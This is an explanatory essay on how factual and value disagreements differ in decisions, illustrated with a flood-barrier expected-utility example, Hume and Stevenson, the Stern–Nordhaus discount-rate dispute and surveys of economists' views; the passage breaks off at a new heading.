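# Factual and Value Disagreement in Decisions, and Whether Preferences Can Be Right or Wrong

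## Beliefs, preferences and two kinds of disagreement

In philosophy and decision theory, a factual disagreement is a difference in beliefs about what is or will be the case. A value disagreement is a difference in what people want, or in what they judge to be good, that would remain if they shared all their beliefs about the facts. Two town councillors who vote differently on a flood barrier may expect different weather, or they may expect the same weather but care differently about who is flooded. The votes are the same in both cases, but river records might reconcile the councillors only if they expect different weather.

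Philosophers have argued since at least the eighteenth century about how much factual and value disagreements differ, and about whether a preference can be mistaken or only the beliefs behind it. Economists and decision theorists face the same questions when they design rules for combining many people's beliefs and preferences.

### The basic terms

A belief is a view of how things are or will be. Beliefs come in degrees, expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. A preference ranks one outcome or option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They are subjective because they always belong to a person or group. They are comparative, unlike "X is good", which doesn't rank X against anything in particular. And because they are evaluations, they differ from statements of fact.

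A value judgement is a claim that something is good, bad, better or worse. "I want X more" reports the speaker's preference, while "X is better" doesn't mention the speaker or anyone else. A person's preferences and value judgements can differ, as when a smoker judges that quitting would be better but wants the cigarette more. If one councillor says she wants a barrier more than a sports hall and another says he wants the hall more, both can be telling the truth. But if one claims that the barrier is better for the town and the other denies it, they seem to contradict each other. *Moral Disagreement* (Tersman, 2021) describes a common objection to theories that ignore this difference. If "meat-eating is wrong" only meant "I disapprove of meat-eating", a person who asserted it and a person who denied it could both be right, so a typical moral dispute would not be a disagreement.

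A mere taste, such as liking coffee without sugar, is a preference about one's own experience that carries no claim on anyone else, so nobody has to defend it. The boundary is not sharp. For example, a dislike of noisy restaurants starts as a taste but becomes something to negotiate when friends choose where to eat together. Most preferences about public decisions, however, are clearly more than mere tastes.

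Utility is a number that represents how strongly someone prefers an outcome. The word used to mean a quantity of pleasure, and economists held that people preferred whatever gave them more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and his argument led to preference becoming the basic notion instead. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, then developed formal ways to represent the strength of preferences numerically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that, in this newer sense, theorists construct utilities to reflect a preference ordering. It would therefore be backwards to say that a person prefers an outcome because it has more utility for her.

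### The flood barrier

Suppose a town can build a barrier that would completely stop a flood. Paying for the barrier would mean a loss of 30 units of utility, and a flood without the barrier would mean a loss of 100. Whoever is deciding therefore regards the flood as slightly more than three times as bad as paying for the barrier. Ana, a councillor, thinks the probability of a flood is 0.4.

The standard way to combine these numbers is to multiply the utility of each possible outcome of an option by that outcome's probability and add up the results, which gives the option's expected utility.

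- Building: −30, whatever the river does.
- Not building: (0.4 × −100) + (0.6 × 0) = −40.

An expected loss of 40 is worse than a certain loss of 30, so Ana builds. With these costs, building is better for anyone who puts the chance of a flood above 0.3.

Ana's colleague Ben accepts her figures of 30 and 100 but thinks the chance of a flood is only 0.2. His expected loss from leaving the river alone is 20, so he votes against. Carla agrees with Ana that the chance is 0.4, but she cares less about the riverside streets and counts the flood as a loss of 60. Her expected loss is 24, so she also votes against. A hydrologist with better data might resolve Ben's disagreement with Ana, but not Carla's, because Carla and Ana disagree only about how much the damage matters.

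In the formula, the probability is a belief and the utilities stand for preferences. But a real cost estimate, such as 100, normally combines a forecast (how many houses the water would reach, what repairs would cost) with a view of how much those losses matter. In this example everyone agrees on the physical damage, so Ana's 100 and Carla's 60 differ only because Ana minds the damage more than Carla does.

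### Hume on reason and desire

The classic argument for keeping wants and beliefs apart comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume was arguing against the old view that to live well, people must let reason win out over passion, his word for desires and emotions. He argued that reason compares ideas, as in arithmetic, and works out causes and effects, but that neither activity moves anyone to act without a desire. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know how much will pay his debts. Someone who cares about neither a cause nor its effect won't be moved by learning that they are connected.

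Hume concluded that reason cannot hold back a desire either, because only a contrary impulse could do that. When people seem to reason themselves out of doing something, he thought, a calm desire has overcome a violent one. Calm desires, such as kindness to children and the love of life, disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for reason.

Hume's second argument was about truth. A belief can be false because it represents something, and the thing may be otherwise, but he thought a passion represents nothing. A man's anger is a state he is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, and there is nothing outside it that it could fail to match. In his most famous example, Hume concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He said the same of choosing one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest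 discomfort. He was not recommending either preference, and he wrote later in the *Treatise* that actions may deserve praise or blame without being reasonable or unreasonable. Whatever is wrong with a man who would trade the world for his finger, on Hume's view he has not made a mistake of fact or logic.

Hume allowed that people can loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on one of two kinds of false belief. The first is a belief in something that does not exist, as when Ana dreads a flood from a river that engineers diverted last year. The second is a mistake about causes and effects, as when the danger is real but she backs a barrier too low to stop it. He still put the fault in the judgement, not the passion, and expected the passion to give way once the judgement was corrected. He gave the example of wanting a fruit because he thinks it delicious. Once he is convinced that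 it is not, he wrote, "my longing ceases".

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume describes a man who mistakes a disagreeable fruit for a delicious one and also goes the wrong way about reaching it. Hume denied that there could be a third kind of error, which would have to be something like wanting the wrong thing while getting all the facts right. Later philosophers disagree about whether that is possible. Jonathan Dancy, T. M. Scanlon and Russ Shafer-Landau have all challenged his premise that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone, arguing that some beliefs do motivate, or at least can produce states that do. Others hold that an attitude can fit or fail to fit its object without being a copy of it, which would leave room for error even if Hume was right about motivation.

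### From "is" to "ought"

Near the end of the same discussion, Hume remarked that the moral writers he had read would for a while make claims about what is and is not the case, concerning God or human affairs, and then, without warning, put an "ought" in every sentence. He wanted an explanation of how "ought" claims could follow from claims so different from them, and he plainly doubted that anyone had one.

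Later philosophers hardened this into the rule that no "is" entails an "ought". As Millgram (1997) points out in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)*, the rule is so closely associated with Hume that it is nicknamed "Hume's Law". Scholars still dispute what the original passage means, but the rule is easy to apply without settling that dispute. A 0.4 chance of a flood, a loss of 100 and a price of 30 do not entail that the town ought to build a barrier. Somebody has to add that the town ought to take the option with the smaller expected loss. Residents' wishes are facts too, so even if most residents want a barrier, it takes a further premise to conclude that they should get one.

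The missing premise is often so widely shared that nobody notices it. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik (2019) compares two states of society, in one of which people are healthier, richer, freer, better educated and more secure. These facts alone do not imply that this state is better in any respect. That conclusion also requires the premise that it is good for people to be healthier, richer and so on. Even if everybody accepts this premise and it can safely be left out of a conversation, it is still a value judgement rather than a finding. For this reason, Pattanaik doubts that economists can have a value-free science of welfare.

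### Stevenson: disagreement in belief and in attitude

Charles Leslie Stevenson, an American philosopher who studied moral language, used these ideas to explain what happens when people argue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* describes the central distinction in his *Ethics and Language* (1944), between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. People disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot all be true and at least one of them wants to change the other's mind. A couple disagree in this way if one thinks their wedding anniversary is in June and the other thinks it is in July. People disagree in attitude when their attitudes for or against things cannot all be satisfied and at least one of them wants to reconcile those attitudes. Two friends who want to dine together disagree in this way if one wants to go somewhere with music and the other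 wants somewhere quiet, and they don't dispute any facts about restaurants. Stevenson's purest example is John, who accepts everything his mother believes about the dangers of football but still wants to play against her wishes.

"Attitude" here covers desires, plans, intentions and approval. Stevenson distinguished disagreement in attitude from disagreement about attitudes. If Ana thinks most residents want the barrier and Ben thinks they don't, they disagree about the residents' attitudes, which is a factual disagreement that a survey could settle.

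Stevenson held that two people disagree only if at least one wants to change the other's mind. Michael Ridge objects that people who have never met can disagree. A later revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* reports this objection and plausibly replies that Stevenson was mostly interested in the activity of having a disagreement, which is different from the state of disagreeing. The state of disagreeing is enough for comparing what people believe and want.

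Most real disputes involve both kinds of disagreement. When a union demands higher wages and a company refuses, they disagree in attitude. They may also hold different beliefs about how far the cost of living has risen, or about what the company can afford. Stevenson thought that the disagreement in attitude nevertheless determines which facts are worth raising (only those that might shift somebody's attitude) and when the argument is over. The dispute ends when the two sides agree on a wage, even if they never agree about the company's accounts, and agreement about the accounts does not end it while their aims still differ.

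This is why he gave science an indirect role. Scientific methods can change what people believe, and new beliefs can change attitudes, as when employees turn against a chief executive after learning what she earns. So science can settle a disagreement in attitude to the extent that it rests on a disagreement in belief. If people's attitudes would stay opposed even after they agreed on every fact, a scientist has no further way to resolve the disagreement. Stevenson raised this only as a possibility, writing that the growth of knowledge "may leave many disputes about values permanently unsolved". Yale denied him tenure, apparently over his related conclusion that some ethical disputes have no rational resolution.

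Preferences also influence beliefs. People believe they will win the lottery because they want to win, and a drinker who wants another beer finds reasons to think the pub is still open. So a belief that seems to explain someone's attitude may itself result from that attitude, and correcting the belief may change the attitude less than one would hope.

Stevenson also held the stronger thesis that moral judgements consist at least partly of attitudes. Moral realists, who think there are objective moral truths, reject this thesis and treat a dispute about whether meat-eating is wrong as a conflict of beliefs, much like a dispute about the age of the Earth. The practical distinction between the two kinds of disagreement does not depend on which side is right. Both sides can accept, as Tersman notes, that moral disagreements typically come with clashing desires and often stem from differing beliefs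 about non-moral facts.

### Basic and derived preferences

In Stevenson's scheme, Ana and Ben disagree in attitude, because she is for the barrier and he is against it. But they would agree about the barrier as soon as they agreed about the river. To distinguish their disagreement from Ana and Carla's, we have to look at what a preference depends on.

A derived preference is one that a person holds because she believes its object leads to something else she wants. A basic preference does not depend on any such belief. Preferences over goods are nearly always derived. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a load of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Hume made the same point when he called the willing of a means "only secondary", because people become indifferent to a means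 once they are shown that it will not work. Ana's preference for the barrier is derived, because she would rather keep the 30 units if the river were diverted. A preference can also be partly basic and partly derived, as when a person wants honesty in officials both for its own sake and because it saves money.

Value judgements divide in the same way. Many people disagree about the death penalty because they have different beliefs about its effects, and some would change sides if the evidence came out the other way. A test for telling these judgements apart goes back to the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote about how they differ in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967). Roughly, a value judgement is basic for a person if she would hold it under every factual assumption, including those she thinks are false, and non-basic otherwise.

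"The town should build the barrier" is not a basic judgement, because Ana would drop it if the chance of a flood were 0.1. "Nobody should lose a home to a flood" is a stronger candidate. But suppose the houses were already condemned, and every family had somewhere nicer to go and was eager to leave. Ana might then find that she had cared about people's security and not about the buildings. A single assumption that would make her abandon a judgement shows that it is not basic, but no number of assumptions it survives can prove that it is, since she might abandon it under the next one. Any claim to have found the basic judgements behind a value disagreement is therefore provisional.

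### Four combinations

Two people can have the same or different beliefs and the same or different preferences, which gives four combinations. The table compares Ana with four colleagues who all face the same bill of 30 for the barrier. Besides Ben and Carla, who were introduced earlier, it includes Emil, who agrees with Ana about everything, and Dora, who thinks a flood is less likely than Ana does but minds it twice as much.

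| Colleague | Beliefs and preferences compared with Ana's | Chance of flood | Loss from flood | Expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emil | Same beliefs, same preferences | 0.4 | 100 | 40 | Build |
| Ben | Different beliefs, same preferences | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | Don't build |
| Carla | Same beliefs, different preferences | 0.4 | 60 | 24 | Don't build |
| Dora | Different beliefs, different preferences | 0.2 | 200 | 40 | Build |

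Two people have the same preferences only if they rank outcomes the same way, where an outcome includes what happens to everyone concerned. Two people who each want the last seat on a bus have the same desire in a loose sense, but that desire brings them into conflict because each prefers the outcome in which they get the seat.

A difference in belief does not always affect the decision, either. A councillor who put the probability of a flood at 0.9 would disagree sharply with Ana about the risk but vote with her on the barrier, because both of their probabilities are above 0.3. They could leave the hydrology unresolved, just as Stevenson's union and company could leave the accounts unresolved.

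Dora and Ana reach the same expected loss and cast the same vote, though they disagree about both the river and the harm. Two people can even support an act for opposite reasons. One resident might want riverside house prices to rise and believe the barrier will raise them, while another wants prices to fall, so that her children can afford to live there, and believes the barrier will lower them because it is an ugly concrete wall. Both sign the petition. Theorists of group decisions call this spurious unanimity, in which conflicting beliefs and conflicting values happen to cancel out. At most one resident can be right about prices, and if both learned which one was right, the other would have a reason to withdraw her signature.

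## Finding out whether a dispute is about facts or values

One way to find out how far a dispute depends on facts is to imagine that each person adopts the other's view of the facts, keeps her own values and chooses again. If her choice changes, her original choice depended on her beliefs. If it doesn't, learning that the other side had the facts right would not change her choice. This swap test turns Stevenson's distinction between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude into something one can calculate.

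Ana and Ben, the councillors who both count a flood as a loss of 100, are an easy case. If Ana adopts Ben's probability of 0.2, her expected loss falls to 20, less than the barrier's cost of 30, so she votes against it. If Ben adopts Ana's probability of 0.4, his expected loss rises to 40 and he votes for it. Once they agree on a probability, whatever it is, they will vote the same way. Ana and Carla already share a probability, so exchanging beliefs changes neither vote.

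### When the answer depends on the facts

Now suppose Ben also minds a flood only half as much as Ana does, so he counts it as a loss of 50. He and Ana then differ in both beliefs and values. His expected loss from leaving the river alone is 0.2 × 50 = 10, while Ana's is 40.

| Chance of flood that both accept | Ana's expected loss | Ben's expected loss | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 10 | Neither builds |
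| 0.4 | 40 | 20 | Ana builds, Ben doesn't |
| 0.7 | 70 | 35 | Both build |

The dispute will end if Ana accepts Ben's view of the river, but not if Ben accepts hers, because he will still vote the same way. So whether learning the facts would end their dispute depends on what the facts are.

Ana still builds when the chance of a flood is above 0.3, and Ben now builds only when it is above 30/50, or 0.6. If they share a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, they still disagree about building, and otherwise they agree. It is therefore better to run the test over every plausible state of the facts than over only the two that the parties believe in. This also helps the council decide whether to pay for a hydrologist. If her answer will almost certainly fall between 0.3 and 0.6, it won't settle the vote, even if the council learns a lot about the river from it.

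The test assumes that values stay the same when beliefs change. If Ana's 100 included a forecast of the damage, new evidence could change the 100 as well as the 0.4, and someone would have to remove the forecast before running the test.

### Why there is no single percentage

The share of the disagreement that seems factual depends on whether we change the probability or the loss first. Ana's expected loss is 40 and Ben's is 10, a gap of 30. If we first change Ana's probability to Ben's, her expected loss falls from 40 to 20, so beliefs seem to account for 20 of the 30 and values for the other 10. If we instead first change her loss from 100 to 50, her expected loss also falls to 20, and changing the probability then lowers it only to 10, so beliefs account for 10 and values for 20.

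Neither order is the correct one. They give different results because a belief about the flood matters more to someone who minds floods more. A 0.2 fall in the probability is worth 20 to a person who stands to lose 100 but only 10 to a person who stands to lose 50. Averaging the two orders would give 15 each, which is a reasonable convention, but no fact about Ana or Ben makes it the true answer.

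Ratios cleanly separate the factual and value parts of a disagreement only when expected loss is a simple product, as it is in this example. Ana's expected loss is four times Ben's because she thinks the flood is twice as likely and minds it twice as much, and each difference doubles the loss whichever is counted first. In most real decisions, forecasts and values combine in more complicated ways, so a claim that a dispute is "70% factual" needs to come with the method used to calculate the number.

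### Stern and Nordhaus on the climate

A famous dispute between economists suits the test because both sides put numbers on their assumptions. In October 2006 Nicholas Stern and his team published a review for the British government that urged strong, immediate action against climate change. William Nordhaus, an American who had spent years modelling climate policy, favoured carbon controls that would start gently and tighten over decades.

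Much of the argument was about the discount rate, which converts future costs and benefits into present values. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) gives the example that, at a rate of 3%, £103 a year from now has a present value of £100. The choice of rate hardly matters over one year, but the costs of cutting emissions come now and most of the benefits come many decades later, so compounding turns a small difference in the rate into an enormous difference in the present value of those benefits.

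Economists often calculate the rate with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, the same Ramsey who found a way to measure the strength of preferences:

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, which gives people's well-being less weight merely because it comes later. If δ is zero, a person born in 2150 counts as much as a person alive today. The term η (eta) is how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. So with growth of 2%, a dollar next year does about 2% less good than a dollar today when η is 1, and about 4% less when η is 2. Adding δ gives the full discount for the year.

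Stern used a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus used a δ of 1.5%, an η of 2 and growth of 2%, which gives 5.5%. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) puts Nordhaus's long-term rate at 4.5%, which follows from his δ and η if growth slows to 1.5%. The table keeps his growth figure at 2% and shows what 100 dollars in a hundred years is worth today. Each row keeps one side's δ and η and changes only the growth forecast.

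| | Growth of 1.3% (Stern) | Growth of 2% (Nordhaus) |
|---|---|---|
| Stern's δ and η | 1.4% a year: $24.90 | 2.1% a year: $12.51 |
| Nordhaus's δ and η | 4.1% a year: $1.80 | 5.5% a year: $0.47 |

Before the swap, Stern's figure is more than fifty times Nordhaus's. If both accept growth of 1.3%, it is still about fourteen times as large, and if both accept 2%, about twenty-six times. Suppose a project costs 10 dollars now and prevents 100 dollars of damage in a century. Under either growth forecast, it is worth doing with Stern's δ and η but not with Nordhaus's, so agreeing about growth would not settle whether to do it.

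Agreeing on the growth rate would settle the dispute for some other projects. At a price of 15 dollars, both sides would turn the project down if they agreed on growth of 2%, and at a price of 1 dollar, both would accept it if they agreed on 1.3%. How much of the 4.1-point gap between the two discount rates is due to growth again depends on the order in which one changes the inputs. Growth accounts for 0.7 points (about a sixth) if one changes it in Stern's formula, and for 1.4 (about a third) if one changes it in Nordhaus's. Either way, δ and η account for most of the gap.

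Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting climate change*, reached much the same conclusion by comparing books. He imagines a worried citizen who reads Stern, Nordhaus and an earlier study by William Cline, and can't understand why they recommend such different policies when all of them expect income per person to keep growing at about 1–2% a year. Dasgupta points out that Cline used values of δ and η very close to Stern's and called for aggressive action in 1992, long before the new climate science that newspapers had presented as the basis of Stern's case. The comparison is close to an experiment that changes the facts while holding the values fixed, so it is strong evidence that Stern's conclusion came from his choice of δ and η rather than from the new science.

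Even δ is partly a factual matter. Dasgupta notes that a theory that treats all generations alike can still have a positive δ if society faces a constant risk of extinction, since there may be nobody left to enjoy the later benefits. On that reading, δ is a forecast of the extinction risk. A δ of 0.1% would mean about a 10% chance that humanity dies out within a century, and a δ of 1.5% about a 78% chance. The risk of extinction might therefore justify Stern's 0.1%, but it can hardly be the reason for Nordhaus's 1.5%.

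### Reading values from markets

Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, objected that Stern's recommendations depended decisively on a discount rate near zero. He had a different justification for the discount rate, which makes the dispute one about facts. On his approach, which economists call descriptive, the formula has to match the returns that investors actually earn. If capital earns 5.5% a year, δ and η should be chosen so that the formula gives 5.5%. Their values then depend on observation, and a critic can say that Stern has the wrong numbers.

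The case for using market returns is that money spent on the climate could have been invested elsewhere. Ten dollars invested at 5.5% would grow to more than 2,100 dollars in a century. If spending the same ten dollars on a climate project would produce only 100 dollars' worth of benefits, people in the next century would seem better off with the investment. This argument is serious, and people can accept it without thinking that future people matter less. But it holds only if somebody would actually leave the money invested for a hundred years and then give it to the people harmed by the climate.

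A market return also can't determine both δ and η, because it is one number and the formula has two unknowns once growth is given. With growth of 2%, a return of 5.5% fits a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2, but also a δ of 0.1% and an η of 2.7. So the return alone can't show that people give less weight to later generations' welfare because it comes later. It could equally result from a dislike of inequality between richer and poorer generations.

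Another objection is that market returns reflect only some people's preferences. *Discounting Nordhaus* draws on classical growth theory, in which the formula describes how the owners of capital save. On that theory, a government that infers δ and η from market returns adopts the preferences of capital owners. People not yet born have no influence on those returns. Dasgupta adds that deciding how to spread one's own spending over a lifetime is a different ethical question from deciding how much to leave to one's children, though the standard formula treats the two alike.

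The descriptive approach also has to derive an "ought" from an "is". Suppose everyone agreed that investors behave as though δ were 1.5%. Someone who believes, as Ramsey did, that each generation's well-being should count equally could accept this and still deny that a government should copy investors, so she would have no reason to change her δ. Stern and Nordhaus therefore disagree about a value, and also about whether it can be determined from data.

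People can still argue usefully about values. In a passage that the Cato Institute quotes, Nordhaus imagines that scientists find a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. He calculates that, by Stern's method, it would be worth paying 15% of the world's consumption today to remove it. The damage grows with the economy almost as fast as the 1.4% discount rate shrinks its present value, so centuries of tiny losses add up to a large sum. Nordhaus is asking Stern's supporters whether they stand by what their values imply, without offering any new fact about the climate. They have to either accept the payment or change part of their position.

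### What discounting experts disagree about

Drupp and colleagues wanted to know what divided the profession beyond Stern and Nordhaus, so in 2014 they wrote to 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals. They asked separately for each expert's growth forecast, δ, η, expected risk-free interest rate and recommended discount rate. The 185 who gave numbers recommended rates from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%.

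The experts disagreed most visibly about δ. Zero was the most common answer, and 38% of the experts chose a value between 0% and 0.1%, as Stern had, but the mean was 1.1% and the highest answer was 8%. Growth forecasts had a mean of 1.7% and were somewhat less spread out, although three experts expected the economy to shrink. Answers on η ranged from 0 to 5, with a median of 1.

The survey also asked how much weight a government should give to ethical questions of justice towards future generations, and how much to forecasts of financial returns. On average the experts gave 62% to ethics, and four-fifths of them gave some weight to both. An expert who gave all the weight to financial returns would typically recommend a rate two percentage points higher than one who gave it all to ethics.

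These answers cannot split the whole disagreement into facts and values, because the experts' recommended rates also depended on other considerations. When Drupp and colleagues put each person's δ, η and growth forecast into the Ramsey formula, the result matched that person's recommended rate in only 36 cases. On average the formula gave 3.5%, while the experts recommended 2.3%. Many explained that they had allowed for factors the three numbers leave out, such as uncertainty about growth or the rising value of scarce natural goods.

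The respondents were nevertheless closer to agreeing on a rate than on the reasons for it. When they gave a range of acceptable rates, 77% of them included 2%, 58% included Stern's 1.4%, and 31% included Nordhaus's 4.5%. Europeans were more likely to reply than others and tended to recommend lower rates, so the true average recommendations may be slightly higher. Still, a government that needed only a rate most respondents accepted could have chosen 2% without settling what people owe to their descendants.

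### Friedman's claim

The discounting dispute was mostly about values, but the economist Milton Friedman thought that most policy disputes were not. In his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1966), he suggested that disinterested citizens in the Western world disagree about economic policy mostly because they predict different results. He thought research could in principle remove such disagreements, but he described differences in basic values as "differences about which men can ultimately only fight".

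Friedman's main example was the minimum wage. He thought that supporters and opponents both want workers to earn enough to live on. Supporters predict that a legal minimum will raise low wages without putting many people out of work, while opponents predict that the job losses will outweigh the gains and make poverty worse. Friedman conceded that people who agreed about the economic effects might not fully agree about the law, since they could still differ about its social or political effects. He also recognised that his claim was factual and that evidence could show it to be wrong.

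The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a system of government that separates votes on values from bets on facts. In *Beware Value Talk*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he asks readers to review their last ten decisions. He expects them to find that they knew roughly what they wanted and that the hard part was working out the facts. He suspects that people talk about values so much because it lets them show loyalty to their side.

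A reader replied that in politics "what we want" includes what is good for other people, and that nobody can find this out by trying things and seeing how they feel.

The objection has some force, and Hanson's claim also differs from Friedman's. Carla might spend a month studying the river because she is sure how much she minds a flood but unsure how likely one is. She would then need facts more than anything else to make her own decision, even though she and Ana differ only in how much they mind the damage.

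### Testing the claim on economists

Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, tested Friedman's claim on people it should fit well. In the summer of 1996 they sent questionnaires to specialists at 40 leading American research universities. They received replies from 65 labour economists, who study work and wages, and 69 public economists, who study taxation and public spending.

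The economists rated policy proposals in their own field from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favour). They also estimated relevant quantities, such as how many teenage jobs a higher minimum wage would destroy. They then answered four questions about values, covering income redistribution, the choice between efficiency and equality, and the balance between individual and social responsibility.

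The respondents disagreed widely about policy. At least three-quarters of them took the same side on only one of the 13 proposals, a higher tax on petrol. Fuchs and colleagues then calculated the correlations between the policy ratings and the other answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Median correlation, ignoring sign | Labour economists | Public economists |
|---|---|---|
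| Values and policy opinions | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Factual estimates and policy opinions | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Factual estimates and the policies they should bear on | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Friedman's own example, the minimum wage, gave his view especially little support. The typical labour economist thought that a 10% rise in the minimum wage would reduce teenage employment by 1%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from no loss to a loss of 3%. Differences in these estimates accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in support for a higher minimum wage, while differences in values accounted for 51%. Adding the estimates to the values explained virtually nothing more. An earlier survey by Robert Whaples found that labour economists who expected larger job losses were less supportive of an increase, but he did not take their values into account.

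Factual beliefs mattered more on some questions. Economists who blamed more of the pay gap between men and women on discrimination were more opposed to abolishing affirmative action, whatever their values. Those who expected pupils to do better under state funding of schools were more likely to favour it, and their factual estimates explained about twice as much of the variation in their support as their values did. So Friedman's account fits some disputes quite well, but it looks wrong as a general description of these economists.

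Unions are a useful test case because labour economists had nearly settled one of the main facts. Half of them put the effect of unions on wages between 10% and 15%, and Fuchs and colleagues credit this agreement to H. Gregg Lewis, who spent years reconciling other people's results. Yet the economists' ratings of a proposal to make it easier to form unions were scattered across the scale. This might be partly because they still disagreed about whether unions make workers more productive. But a large wage effect also means both more money for workers and a bigger distortion of the labour market, and economists who agree on its size can disagree about which matters more.

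The result has several limitations. Respondents may have understood the factual questions in different ways, which would make the estimates look less important than they were. The survey may also have left out the facts that mattered most, since on average values and estimates together explained only 38% of the variation in labour economists' policy opinions and 27% in public economists'. Friedman was writing about disinterested citizens in the 1950s, whereas the survey covered 134 academics in 1996. Finally, a correlation across a group is no substitute for the swap test, and Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask what new information would change the economists' minds.

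Other evidence gives Friedman some support. The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, reported that a panel of economists was unanimous in 32 of 80 surveys and disagreed most where there was little research, as one would expect if evidence produces agreement. The level of agreement may also depend on which questions the surveys included. Fuchs and colleagues mention an earlier poll of 464 economists that found considerable consensus, but mainly on questions about how the economy works. On its seven questions about what governments should do, the answers were close to evenly split.

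### Do the value questions measure values?

Fuchs and colleagues considered the objection that people's stated values may partly reflect their factual beliefs, which would undermine the whole comparison. For example, an economist who believes that redistribution greatly harms the economy may say she puts little value on equality when she means that pursuing it does too much harm. The researchers were not persuaded, partly because answers to the four value questions were much more closely correlated than opinions on different policies were. But they admitted that they could not think of a decisive test.

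One pair of their questions comes close to being such a test. The first asked whether the government should redistribute more income, and the second asked the same thing but told everyone to assume that this would cause no loss of efficiency. The assumption raised labour economists' support by about 12 points out of 100 and public economists' support by about 16, which shows that beliefs about lost efficiency were influencing answers to the first question. But the economists were still divided on the second question. Labour economists' answers were slightly more spread out than on the first, and public economists' slightly less.

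A survey comes closest to the swap test when it asks people to choose under stated facts. This relies on respondents accepting those facts. Someone convinced that redistribution always has a cost may find it hard to answer as though it had none.

### When values shape beliefs

People's values can also shape their factual beliefs, which makes their own accounts of why they disagree unreliable. Friedman wrote that laymen and experts alike are tempted to adjust their factual conclusions to fit strong views about what ought to happen. If an opponent of the minimum wage expects large job losses because she dislikes the law, the dispute looks factual, but new evidence may do little to end it.

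The best-known experiment on this kind of reasoning concerned the death penalty. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, describes how in 1979 Lord and colleagues recruited 24 students who favoured capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it didn't. One study compared different states, while the other compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the penalty. In the version given to half of the students, the comparison between states supported deterrence, and in the other version it counted against it.

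Students on both sides thought better of whichever study agreed with them, regardless of its method. One supporter of the death penalty praised the researchers for choosing states carefully when their comparison favoured deterrence, while another complained about the choice of states when the same comparison went the other way. After reading the same mixed evidence, the two groups were further apart than before.

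The students' prior beliefs about the evidence, rather than their moral views, may explain how they judged the studies. Each group already thought that the existing research supported its side, and it can be reasonable to look harder at a result that conflicts with a lot of other evidence. MacCoun accepts that some uneven treatment of evidence is defensible for this reason. In another experiment, Koehler gave people beliefs about made-up issues on which they can hardly have had any moral views, and they still rated studies more highly when the results agreed with those beliefs. So a prior belief can produce the effect even when values aren't involved. But in the death penalty experiment, mixed evidence also left people more extreme, which is harder to defend.

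Expertise doesn't reliably stop people from judging evidence by whether it suits their views. Mahoney asked specialists in changing behaviour through rewards to review a paper on whether rewards undermine motivation. Different reviewers received versions with identical methods but different results, and they judged the methods more favourably when the results suited their own approach. The paper also contained an accidental typing error, which reviewers who disliked the results were more likely to notice.

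The economists' answers show a milder pattern. Among labour economists, 30% of the correlations between values and factual estimates were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Fuchs and colleagues could not tell whether values had influenced the estimates or the other way round. Their respondents were also overconfident. For each estimate, they gave a range they were 95% certain contained the right answer, but on a typical question about 40% of the labour economists' ranges missed the group's average. People who are that confident will not easily adopt somebody else's beliefs, which the swap test requires.

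The order of questions can also affect the answers. Fuchs and colleagues gave half of the labour economists the factual questions before the policy ones. The order made no clear difference to most answers, but economists who had just estimated how people respond to wages were less willing to raise welfare payments to poor families. They may have considered a fact they would otherwise have overlooked. If so, two economists could disagree about welfare despite sharing the same beliefs and values, because they had different things in mind when they answered.

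Sometimes the two sides of a dispute are discussing different facts. The philosopher Fabienne Peter argues in *The blurred line between facts and values* that the factual and evaluative sides of a political dispute cannot always be separated, because factual claims depend on conventions that involve values. Fuchs and colleagues found a small example when they asked public economists what share of American wealth belonged to the richest 1% of households. They thought this was the most straightforward question in their survey, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 20% to 50%. Some respondents may have counted pensions as wealth while others did not, and the right definition depends on why one is asking. For example, someone worried about whether households have saved enough for retirement has good reason to include pensions. Two economists could therefore give very different figures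 while agreeing about what every household owned.

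## Whether predictions can be made without value judgements

A hydrologist who advises the town council would like to give a probability of flooding that doesn't depend on how bad she, or anyone else, thinks a flood would be. The evidence that people's values influence their factual beliefs shows that this is hard, but not that it is impossible. Some work on the economics of machine learning assumes it is possible.

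### Prediction and judgement

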